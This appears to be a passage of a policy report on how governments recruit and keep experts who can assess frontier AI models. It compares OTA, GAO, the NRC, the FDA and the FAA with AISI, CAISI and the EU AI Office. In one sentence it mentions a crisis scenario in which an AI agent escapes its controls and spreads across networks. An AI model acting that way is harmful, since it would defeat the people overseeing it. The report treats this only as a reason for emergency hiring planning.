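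Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. In March 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million (AIP's *On the Edge* (1995)). Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee that funded it, agreed that the office had done good work but argued that other agencies could do the same job. The House voted to move OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. A Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it. They put the closure in the bill that funded all of Congress's operations, as AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) explained, so a member who wanted to keep OTA would have had to vote against the whole bill. The office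 shut on 29 September 1995.

Other agencies were slow to replace OTA's work. GAO completed its first technology assessment, on using biometrics at the border, in 2002, and had published only 16 by April 2020. In 2019, 24 years after OTA closed, GAO combined existing staff into a dedicated science and technology team. It planned to expand the team from 49 people to as many as 140, about the size of OTA for most of its life. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations (GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025)).

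*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's head, Brown (2026), lists 44 assessments completed or under way since 2019. Eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title. One of these covers how developers build and train generative models, which is close to what an assessor needs to know, but most of the others cover uses of AI in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting.

Congress also has fewer people who can use such advice. The National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Good assessments of AI models will achieve little if committee staff don't have time to read them.

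### Staff numbers from start to finish

| Body | At the start | Highest figure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | About 1,970 in 1975 | About 3,190 in 2018, and more around 2010 | 2,809 in 2025; 2,802 budgeted for 2026; 2,606 requested for 2027 |
| FDA, new drug review | 1,277 in 1992, before fees | 2,503 in 2004 | 2,503 in 2004 |
| OTA | 42 in 1974 | 151 in 1977; 210 in 1993, probably including contractors | None since 1995 |
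| GAO technology team | 49 in 2019 | Plan for 100–140 | None given for the team; all of GAO had 3,556 in 2025 and 3,353 in 2026 |

The table leaves out the FAA because manufacturers' employees do much of the certification, so the agency's headcount would not show how much expertise goes into it. The other figures include managers and support staff, so they overstate the number of people who could judge a design or a drug trial. Even so, the NRC wants 306 people in 2027 for new reactors alone, while AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office probably have no more than 185 technical assessors between them.

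### Why the numbers rose and fell

Fees worked at the FDA because they brought in more money when companies submitted more drugs. An agency on a fixed budget gets no extra money when its workload rises. For example, the American office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply (Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*).

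But fees do not protect the NRC's budget from cuts. Companies that hold its licences pay about 85% of the budget, yet the White House and Congress still decide how much the agency can spend. Fees can therefore pay for experts only as long as the government wants to employ them. The 2027 request would cut the budget by $79 million, which would lower the companies' fees by about $63 million and save taxpayers only about $16 million.

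Fee laws can also expire. The FDA can collect drug fees only if Congress renews its authority every five years. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2026), warns that as past deadlines approached, managers prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers. BIO wants the fees renewed, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but a reviewer with other job offers might well leave before the vote. Congress let a similar law lapse in 2023, and Mitch and colleagues note that the government then lost its power to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants.

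Public laboratories gave nuclear regulators access to physicists who could run an experiment to check a company's claim and whose salaries did not depend on the company. Fees alone could not have provided this, and it meant that the NRC did not have to employ an expert on every question. Laboratories and training programmes need steady funding, but the NRC's 2027 budget request would cut reactor research and includes nothing for a university programme in nuclear science and engineering that received $12.4 million in 2026.

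The Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, has lost many of its own nuclear staff. Its office for cleaning up nuclear weapons waste shrank from 1,272 people to 856 between 2023 and 2025, according to GAO figures in the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026). In 2023 the office estimated that it needed 1,515. It now proposes a staff of 950, which would reduce the apparent shortage from 659 to 94 without any hiring. Official vacancy figures for AI experts could understate a shortage in the same way.

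Delegation probably weakens a regulator's skill because engineers stay good at testing by running tests. If Boeing's employees run the tests and FAA engineers read the results, the next generation of FAA engineers will have less experience to draw on when a result looks odd. The 737 MAX inquiries support this explanation but do not prove it. They showed that the FAA did not understand one important system, but nobody had measured its engineers' skill before and after it delegated more work.

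OTA's experience shows that a founding law gives an office little protection against losing its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists on paper, and Congress could reopen it by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final budget included nothing. GAO has kept its funding but is still shrinking. Its appropriation was the same in 2026 as in 2025, while pay and health insurance cost more, so the money now supports about 200 fewer people. A proposed cut that Congress did not adopt would have put about 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could have ended technology assessment there, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*.

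### Does it matter that AI began in companies?

The main objection to these comparisons is that the government knew more than industry when it began to regulate nuclear power, whereas AI companies have always known more than the government about frontier models. In 1954 companies had to learn about reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories, so a regulator could recruit people who had designed reactors without hiring from the firms it would oversee. In June 2023 Britain's technology department had only one frontier AI researcher.

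Governments own laboratories but have not trained a frontier model of their own, which is a strong objection to copying the nuclear model. A national laboratory could repeat an experiment on a fuel rod, but it could not easily repeat the training of Claude Opus 5 to check what Anthropic had reported about it, even if Anthropic explained how it trained the model. Governments could build some of this capacity, but it would cost far more than hiring a few hundred assessors.

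The objection is much weaker for medicines and aircraft, since companies usually know more than the regulator about those products too. FDA reviewers rarely invented the drugs they assess. They can assess them because the law requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective, and they can withhold approval until the manufacturer answers their questions. AISI and CAISI work mainly through agreements with developers, so even if their staff were as skilled as the FDA's, they might not get the evidence they asked for.

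The government's head start in nuclear power also didn't last. The NRC now competes for engineers with the companies it regulates, and it complains that the federal government pays nuclear engineers less than the power industry offers. So it has much the same recruitment problem as an AI institute, even though government started out behind industry in AI.

Delegation may be even riskier in AI than in aviation. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft before the 737 MAX, and its engineers could at least have recognised that MCAS was important if Boeing had described it properly. An AI institute that left most testing to developers from the start might never gain comparable experience. It could still let developers run many routine tests, as long as its own staff regularly repeated some of them and chose which ones without asking the developer.

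The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest could also arise in AI, regardless of where the expertise originated. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and Britain's AISI belongs to a government that wants AI companies to invest there. Moving the assessors to a separate agency would reduce this conflict but might also cut them off from people they need. When Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, fewer than a quarter of its staff went to the regulator.

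## By what routes do AI experts enter government?

AI experts can join a government permanently, work there on loan from a university or nonprofit, or take a fixed-term job of one to four years, known as a tour of duty. Most of the newer American programmes offer tours of duty. The largest, the US Tech Force, had about 500 engineers working by November 2026, but it mainly recruits people early in their careers to build government software. Fellowships take more experienced people, though only a few dozen a year.

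### Ordinary hiring

In ordinary American civil service hiring, an agency advertises a post, checks which applicants meet its requirements, ranks them and lets a manager choose from the top of the list. It then makes an offer and starts a background check. The agency pays the salary, and the job usually has no end date.

This process takes months. Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, which helps technologists find government work. At a conference in November 2026, she suggested asking whether an agency could hire an interested candidate within two months, MeriTalk reported. If not, the candidate may accept another job first.

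Few federal technical job listings mention AI skills. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical listings since 2016, of which a little over 1,600, just under 3%, mentioned them. The share grew from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when agencies posted 318 AI listings. The Biden administration was then running a hiring drive, and expected to bring in about 250 people by that summer and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. From the start of 2025 until the report's publication in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise.

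These figures are a rough guide to demand, because one listing can fill several posts and Brookings found that some recent adverts for jobs promoting the use of AI never mentioned AI. Many of the jobs also involve building or managing AI systems for an agency's own use, so even a sharp rise in listings might add few assessors.

### Faster hiring authorities

Agencies appoint staff under legal powers called hiring authorities, some of which let them skip parts of the ordinary procedure. Brookings found that about a third of AI job listings used an expedited route, compared with 17% of other technical listings. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical AI talent faster.

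The Institute for Law & AI examined these authorities in its November 2025 report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, and considered three of them promising. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, extendable by two more, and the two employers can share the cost. This is the obvious route for a professor who wants to keep a university post. The Act excludes for-profit companies, so an agency cannot use it to borrow someone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

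An agency can appoint someone from a company as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do. For example, a consultant could advise CAISI on a new kind of test but might not be allowed to run the same tests as its staff. Schedule A, a category of appointments that bypass the usual competitive examination, puts fewer limits on the work but has no arrangement for sharing the cost with another employer.

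Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance can add to the delay. The institute estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance. Horizon notes that the NSA generally requires full clearances, while some of CAISI's work is unclassified, so an expert without a clearance could start at CAISI much sooner.

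### AISI's start-up methods

AISI recruits more like a technology company than a ministry. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test or a technical interview. They then have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. Applicants don't have to use the rigid answer format common in the British civil service. AISI also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts.

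AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, which gives it access to many researchers whom American agencies could not clear. Some of its jobs need security vetting, and the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A newly arrived researcher could probably start work but might have to avoid the more sensitive projects.

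This approach can be quick. The Frontier AI Taskforce built its first team in eleven weeks. But it only works when AISI has vacancies. In November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no open technical roles, even though the autumn Budget had promised the institute more money. AISI may have been between hiring rounds.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also describes the centre as "a startup within government" and offers federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so some recruits from AI companies would not have to move across the country. It must still hire its federal employees through one of the American hiring authorities.

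### Fellowships

A fellowship lets an office add an expert without funding a new salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the Horizon Fellowship, selects fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests. It gives them ten weeks of part-time policy training and pays them for one or two years, while the host office directs their work. Applicants may wait about a year between applying and starting work.

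The Horizon Institute for Public Service's first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advert from early 2026, gives a total of more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in training or being placed that year. Some fellows went to think tanks, so the number who entered government is lower. For the 2027 cohort, Horizon has added a senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience, and junior fellows can go only to think tanks (Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)).

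TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress for 10 to 12 months. The 15 people in its 2026 group advise on subjects including AI, export controls and energy policy (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*). They could help a senator ask a developer better questions, but they don't test models.

The government also runs its own fellowships. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reported that 17 experienced technologists would spend a year at ten agencies in 2026. Two went to NIST, though not necessarily to CAISI.

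Fellows of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation founded by former atomic scientists, develop proposals at the federation rather than fill government posts. One proposal from the autumn 2026 group is for federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, to test models against the government's classified cyber benchmarks, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year. If the government adopted it, one fellow would have made more difference to the government's testing capacity than most fellows who enter government could.

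Some British fellowships involve building software rather than assessing AI developers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced AI fellows who would spend a year making open-source tools for tasks such as deciding which roads to repair first. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran the programme, and Meta contributed $1 million.

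### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists into government, most for two years. OPM gives applicants technical assessments and sends agencies "shared certificates", or lists of vetted candidates. An agency can then make an offer without running its own competition.

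Tech Force started slowly. OPM hoped to have most recruits in post by the end of March 2026 (*Trump Administration Launches Tech Force to Recruit AI Talent for Government Modernization*). By mid-April it had sent agencies the names of just over 700 candidates, but its director, Scott Kupor, was not sure that anyone had started work (FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). As of May, agencies had hired about 200 people, and about 10 of them had started (FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*).

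The pace has since improved. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that about 60 people were at work in June and about 500 in November. At that rate, nearly 90 more people a month, the programme would reach its original goal in about May 2027. Officials blamed the delays on slow onboarding and on veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces a legal advantage in federal hiring.

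Few of the 500 are likely to be assessors. The first two lists contained 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, and the projects planned at launch included putting AI into military drones and building a system for children's savings accounts. A good software engineer could learn to run model evaluations but would need to be taught. Horizon reported in June that the Tech Force would also recruit for AI security work, which is closer to what an assessor does.

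The programme also borrows managers from technology companies. By June it had 37 partner firms, including OpenAI, Google's public sector business, Meta and xAI (MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*). Some of their nominees might already know how frontier models are built. In May, only about 15 managers were in the pipeline, and the first was due to work at OPM itself.

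Recruitment may become more specialised. The Pentagon began its own "War Force" in June under the same programme (Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor said in November that he wanted more tracks for particular departments (Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). A track for CAISI or the NSA could produce assessors, but a larger general intake probably would not.

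### Hiring in a crisis

All these routes are too slow for an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considered emergencies such as someone stealing a frontier model's weights or an AI agent escaping its controls and spreading across networks. The government might then need outside specialists within days or weeks.

The institute argued that permanent staff alone could not meet this need. Keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and people working at AI companies usually have the most current knowledge. The government also cannot predict which specialists it will need.

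The institute's most ambitious proposal was a national AI reserve corps. Members would get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. In a crisis they would become temporary government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute also recommended cheaper measures, such as having agencies list the AI security experts they already employ and add crisis clauses to existing contracts to keep outside specialists on retainer.

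The institute recognised that employers might resist releasing reserve members during a serious AI incident, when both they and the government would need them more. Job protection would help the members but not a company left without its security team. Even with a reserve, the government would need permanent assessors to read each new system card and decide whether there is an emergency.

### The 2026 additions

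President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which resembles the institute's corps and would consist of experts from outside government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so OPM could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

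The memorandum left the difficult details open, including who would choose the members, who would pay them and whether they would get clearances in advance. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among the practical problems. The memorandum is mostly about getting national security agencies to use more AI, so the reserve might spend more time helping them install models than judging developers' claims.

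Horizon started its AI Rapid Response Fellowship the same month, and applications closed on 22 July. The fellowship pays experienced people to work full-time in federal offices for one year. Horizon expects these recruits, unlike those in its main fellowship, to be useful from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists typical experience of two to six years for fellows and 10 to 15 years for senior fellows. Horizon selects fellows through interviews, a short work test and references, and prefers people who have held a security clearance.

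There seems to be no public report that either scheme had placed anyone by the end of November 2026. This is weak evidence about the fellowship, because applications had closed only four months earlier and Horizon might not announce individual placements, especially in security offices. The reserve probably had no members yet. Even a few fellows could matter, because Horizon reported that some agencies with important AI security tasks had few or no people working on AI.

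### Many applicants, few assessors

Many people say they want to do this work. NobleReach, a nonprofit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first cohort, and later cohorts drew 1,300 and 3,000. About 11,000 technologists have expressed interest in government work through the Tech Talent Project. The Federation of American Scientists' fellowship programme had 3,700 applicants in 2026 (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*).

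These numbers can't be added, because the same people often apply to several programmes. They also measure interest rather than skill, since people can apply without ever having trained or attacked a model. Many of these programmes attract people at the start of their careers. In August 2026, OPM set a goal that at least a third of all outside hires across the government should be early-career workers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Hiring them could produce assessors in five years, but does little for an office that needs one now.

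Nobody has published the share of applicants who could already judge a developer's claims. If it were 2% of the federation's 3,700 applicants, that would be 74 people, nearly as many as the estimated 80 assessors at AISI. They would add to the government's capacity only if an agency had suitable posts and could pick them out from the other 3,626 applicants. The Institute for Law & AI found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to identify such people. An agency with no assessors will therefore find it especially hard to choose its first one.

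The evidence suggests that the supply of AI experts narrows mainly after people apply. Agencies advertise few AI jobs, take months to fill them and give many recruits other work. The pool of senior specialists may also be small, but applicant numbers are a poor measure of its size.

### Which route suits which job?

| Route | Who selects and who pays | Time to start | Typical seniority | Length of stay | People |
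| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary US hiring | Agency does both | Months | Any | Usually permanent | 160 AI listings from 2025 to April 2026 |
| US academic secondment | Agency and university agree; they can share the cost | 3–6 months | Usually established | Up to 2 years, or 4 with an extension | No count |
| AISI | AISI does both for its employees | No current figure | Any | Varies | Over 100 technical staff |
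| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon selects and pays; fellows match with a host | About a year | Junior to senior | 1–2 years | 35 in 2026, including think tanks |
| TechCongress | TechCongress selects and pays; fellows match with an office | No figure | Mixed | 10–12 months | 15 in 2026 |
| US Tech Force | OPM screens; agencies choose and pay | 5 months for the first recruits | Mostly early-career | 2 years | About 500 |
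| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Horizon selects and pays | "As soon as possible" | 2 to 15 or more years' experience | 1 year | None reported |
| Strategic Reserve | Undecided | Undecided | "Top" experts | As needed | None reported |

AISI's route looks best for technical assessment, because AISI tests applicants' skills directly, accepts foreigners and puts recruits to work on frontier models. American agencies could easily copy the tests, but they could not easily hire foreigners for classified work. Secondments suit senior academics who have a rare skill, such as designing a biology evaluation, but would never apply for a permanent government job. One-year fellowships are less suitable, because a fellow who needs three months to learn an office's systems and get access to a developer's model has only nine months left to assess it.

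None of the routes is designed to recruit historical expertise. CAISI seeks engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists and measurement specialists, although it also invites others with a passion for AI to get in touch. The Rapid Response Fellowship comes closer because it accepts people who have worked in China studies or intelligence analysis, but its list of relevant fields does not include the conduct of American AI companies. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for Horizon's main programme, mentions historians among the people Horizon has helped into public service. Their training is in how policy works, which would not cover AI companies' past commitments, such as those OpenAI made in 2023.

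Short stays also suit this kind of knowledge poorly, because a fellow would often leave before seeing whether a developer kept its latest commitments. A permanent analyst would be better. Until an agency creates such a post, it could borrow a historian of technology from a university for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, without a new law.

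## What draws AI experts to government and what keeps them away?

Frontier AI developers can pay several times what governments pay, so experts who leave them to assess models for a government need reasons other than money. AISI and CAISI can offer early access to several companies' models and some influence over policy. The European AI Office has legal powers that both lack, yet its two main AI safety posts were empty for at least 18 months. Its experience suggests that slow hiring and narrow eligibility rules can matter as much as pay.

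### How much do governments and developers pay?

Most offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. At the top level, a £70,395 "technical allowance" nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

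CAISI's pay is similar. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, an advert from December 2025 for a research scientist at the centre, offered $120,579 to $195,200.

The AI Office pays less. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that its recent adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The gap in take-home pay is smaller because Commission staff pay no national income tax, only a levy that The Irish Times' *European Commission restarts graduate recruitment for first time since 2019* (2026) described as small. Newer recruits may also earn more. In autumn 2026, the EU was recruiting 240 AI specialists for Commission bodies at a starting salary of €8,911, presumably per month, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*.

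Developers pay far more than any of these. Transformer reported that technical workers at the top companies can easily get seven-figure pay packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, estimated that a suitable scientific adviser for the AI Office could earn six or seven figures at a leading company. These loose estimates probably describe senior researchers better than the engineers who might take a £65,000 job.

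| Employer | Pay | In pounds | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | £65,000–145,000 | £65,000–145,000 | August 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI, research scientist | $120,579–195,200 | About £89,000–145,000 | December 2025 | NIST |
| AI Office | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed | About £41,000–89,000 | 2025 | Transformer |
| Commission bodies, AI specialists | From about €107,000, lightly taxed | From about £94,000 | Autumn 2026 | insider.gr |
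| Developers, technical staff | $1 million or more for some | About £740,000 or more | 2025 | Transformer |

The conversions use the rates implied by Transformer's figures, about $1.35 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro.

No government testing body could match the developers' pay on its present budget. Paying twenty people $1 million each would cost CAISI $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation. A House bill to establish the centre in law contains the same amount for its entire annual budget, FedScoop reported, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

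### Why equity makes the gap wider

Developers pay their staff partly in equity, such as shares, options or units that entitle the holder to some of the profits. Employees usually receive it in stages over several years, so those who leave early give up the part they have not yet received. A government cannot offer pay that grows with the value of an AI company, and should not offer it to someone who will assess that company.

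American conflict-of-interest rules also discourage experts from leaving AI companies for government. A CAISI employee who kept shares in Anthropic could profit from a favourable judgement of its models, so they would normally have to sell the shares or stay out of any work on Anthropic. At a small centre, an assessor who could not work on one of the main developers would be much less useful.

The Institute for Law & AI found that having to sell shares makes short appointments unappealing. Suppose a researcher sells £1 million of shares to join a government for a year, and the price then rises by half. The sale has cost them £500,000 before tax, more than three times AISI's top salary. Someone starting a long career in government might accept that loss, but someone on a one-year appointment would soon be back in the industry without the shares, and might find them hard to replace if the company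 was still private. The price could also fall, but people who work at a successful developer probably expect it to rise.

Restrictions on former officials can interfere with their work long after a brief appointment ends. Conflict-of-interest rules like these deter developers' staff much more than academics, who seldom hold shares in AI developers. The people who know the current models best are therefore the hardest for governments to recruit temporarily.

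### What can governments offer instead?

AISI promises recruits access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, influence over how governments handle AI, opportunities to publish, and freedom from product pressure. These are an employer's claims, but they show what AISI expects recruits to want.

Early access to models should appeal most to academics, who normally get a model when the public does. A developer's employees already have better access to that company's models than AISI is likely to get, but they usually cannot study a rival's unreleased models. AISI's staff can compare unreleased models from several developers.

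Some AI experts have chosen to work in government. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for AISI, Simon Möller went from Google to the AI Office, and Jade Leung and Paul Christiano entered government after working at OpenAI. Their government pay is not public, but it was very probably lower than what a developer would have offered. Irving wrote in a testimonial for AISI that he found technical work there "extremely motivating", though AISI's careers page now describes him as its former chief scientist. A few well-known examples are weak evidence about what most engineers would do.

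A government can withdraw these benefits more easily than it can cut a salary. CAISI's December 2025 advert listed research papers for publication as part of the team's work. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. A scientist who joined partly to publish would have lost that benefit within months. That loss matters especially to an academic on loan, whose next job or promotion may depend on published papers.

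### How much would influence have to be worth?

Suppose a developer offers an expert £400,000 a year and AISI offers its top salary of £145,000. An expert who chooses AISI gives up £255,000 a year. Unless something else makes up for the loss, the chance to influence policy must be worth at least that much to them.

The expert might not influence policy, so success must be worth more than £255,000 a year to them. With a 50% chance of success, it must be worth twice that, or £510,000 a year. With a 25% chance, it must be worth four times as much, or £1.02 million. These probabilities are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how often an assessor changes a decision.

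Income tax and National Insurance take a little under half of British earnings at this level, so the £255,000 loss is nearer £135,000 in take-home pay, and the other amounts fall in proportion. AISI's pension contribution reduces the gap further, and the expert may enjoy the work. But senior researchers who could earn £740,000 or more would give up much more than £255,000.

In this example, raising the chance of influence from 25% to 30% would lower the required value of success from £1.02 million to £850,000. AISI would have to pay the expert another £42,500 a year to have the same effect.

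### Why do officials become experts?

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a similar trade-off to explain why officials acquire expertise. Its mathematical model has a legislature and one official, and lasts two periods. In each period, the legislature decides how much freedom the official has to set policy, and the outcome also depends on events outside anyone's control. An official who makes the effort to become an expert can foresee those events and adjust the policy to suit. After the first period, the official can try to stay or can leave for a better-paid outside job.

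The model has two types of official. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about material rewards. Slackers never become experts, because they will leave for the better-paid job and the expertise would be worth nothing there. For a zealot, becoming an expert pays off if:

G + s × (V − P) > c

G is how much the zealot values better policy in the first period, and c is the cost of becoming an expert. s is the chance of being allowed to keep the job, and P is the pay the zealot gives up by staying. V is how much better the zealot thinks second-period policy would be if they set it instead of a newcomer. Gailmard and Patty assume G is smaller than c, so nobody becomes an expert for the sake of a single period.

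In a made-up example, G is 3, c is 5, V is 8 and P is 4. A zealot who is certain to keep the job gains 7 from becoming an expert, which is more than the cost of 5. If the chance of keeping the job falls to 25%, the gain is only 4, so the zealot doesn't become an expert. Job security only helps if the job also brings influence, because if V were below 4, the zealot would rather leave for the higher pay.

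The legislature wants informed policy, so it gives experts more freedom and accepts that policy will move towards what they prefer. If their views are too far from its own, it gives them no freedom, and its officials know little and soon leave. It cannot get experts who are indifferent to policy, because such people have no reason to stay and learn. Higher government pay does help zealots stay, so the model doesn't support paying officials badly.

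This is a concern for CAISI. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, Transformer reported. Other staff may have concluded that their jobs were less secure. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for tours of duty, which also limit how long officials can stay. The model suggests that these recruits would have little reason to learn things that become worthwhile only over many years in government, such as a detailed history of what each developer has promised.

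V also depends on who would replace the official. When many zealots could fill the post, an official can leave and trust a successor to do the work. Assessors are scarce, so a good one has more reason to stay.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Gailmard and Patty's model concerns expertise that people acquire in government and cannot easily use elsewhere. Many AI experts arrive already trained, because companies and universities have given them good reasons to learn about AI models. Gailmard and Patty say that the job market already rewards portable skills, and that their results require only that some of an official's expertise be specific to the job.

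Portable skills also change how slackers behave. Someone with no interest in policy might spend two years at AISI learning to test unreleased models, then leave for a better-paid job at a developer. The 2007 model excludes this case by assuming that expertise does not raise outside pay enough to tempt slackers to acquire it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modeled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the right policies differ considerably depending on whether officials' expertise has value in the private sector. An institute that recruits machine-learning engineers therefore probably needs to rely more on pay than the 2007 model implies.

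The older model fits historical expertise much better. A developer has little reason to pay someone for knowing which promises it broke, although it might pay for knowledge of how regulators think. People will probably spend years learning this history only if they expect to keep the job and have some say in what the government does with their findings.

### The AI Office's empty posts

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office enforces those rules, so it offers more formal power than AISI or CAISI. That should attract people who care about AI policy. But Gailmard and Patty's model begins with an official who already has a job, and the AI Office had trouble hiring.

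When the European Commission's AI Office opened in May 2024, it had filled every leading post except head of the AI safety unit and chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, as MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported. Petropoulos and Reddel objected that EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and warned that the office would struggle to attract other experts without a well-qualified leader. The Commission found nobody suitable on its staff and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

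The European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in November and December 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported in May 2025 that it had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody. That post and the head of the AI safety unit were both still vacant when the EU's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August. The adviser's post was still vacant in December, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had a head with two decades of experience in digital policy.

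The post of lead scientific adviser eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control autonomous systems. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated but describes the EU as beginning to enforce its rules, which suggests a date of about August 2026. If so, the office had no lead scientific adviser for roughly its first two years.

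Fixed pay grades were part of the problem. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that they left little room to attract people from companies. Britain's civil service has pay grades too, but an allowance lets AISI pay a technical expert almost twice the base salary.

Nationality rules narrowed the choice further. The Commission can hire people who are not EU citizens only under certain conditions, although Transformer reported that its staff must be EU citizens. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. Two years later, the Commission said it preferred a European for the AI adviser's post. Baneth thought there was political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, but doubted that any formal rule required it. Transformer reported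 that this pressure slowed hiring.

The rule does not exclude Europeans who work abroad, such as Abate, an Italian who was working in Britain. But Siddhi Pal, who researches AI policy at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of the best leave for higher pay in the United States, and those who stay often prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. The European Commission can get foreign advice through its outside scientific panel, which includes an Egyptian researcher, but part-time panel members cannot replace permanent testing staff.

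The hiring process also took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some potential recruits took other jobs while they waited. The 2026 competition for AI specialists may not be much quicker. Applicants must take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a test on their own field, and then a written test. AISI's coding tests and technical interviews probably annoy busy experts less and give a better measure of their skills.

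The office still grew from about 100 staff in May 2025 to more than 140 in 2026. It had hoped to reach about 160 by the end of 2025, so hiring seems to have fallen behind. The longest delays were in filling senior posts, for which few people qualify and developers pay the most.

### Is pay the main barrier?

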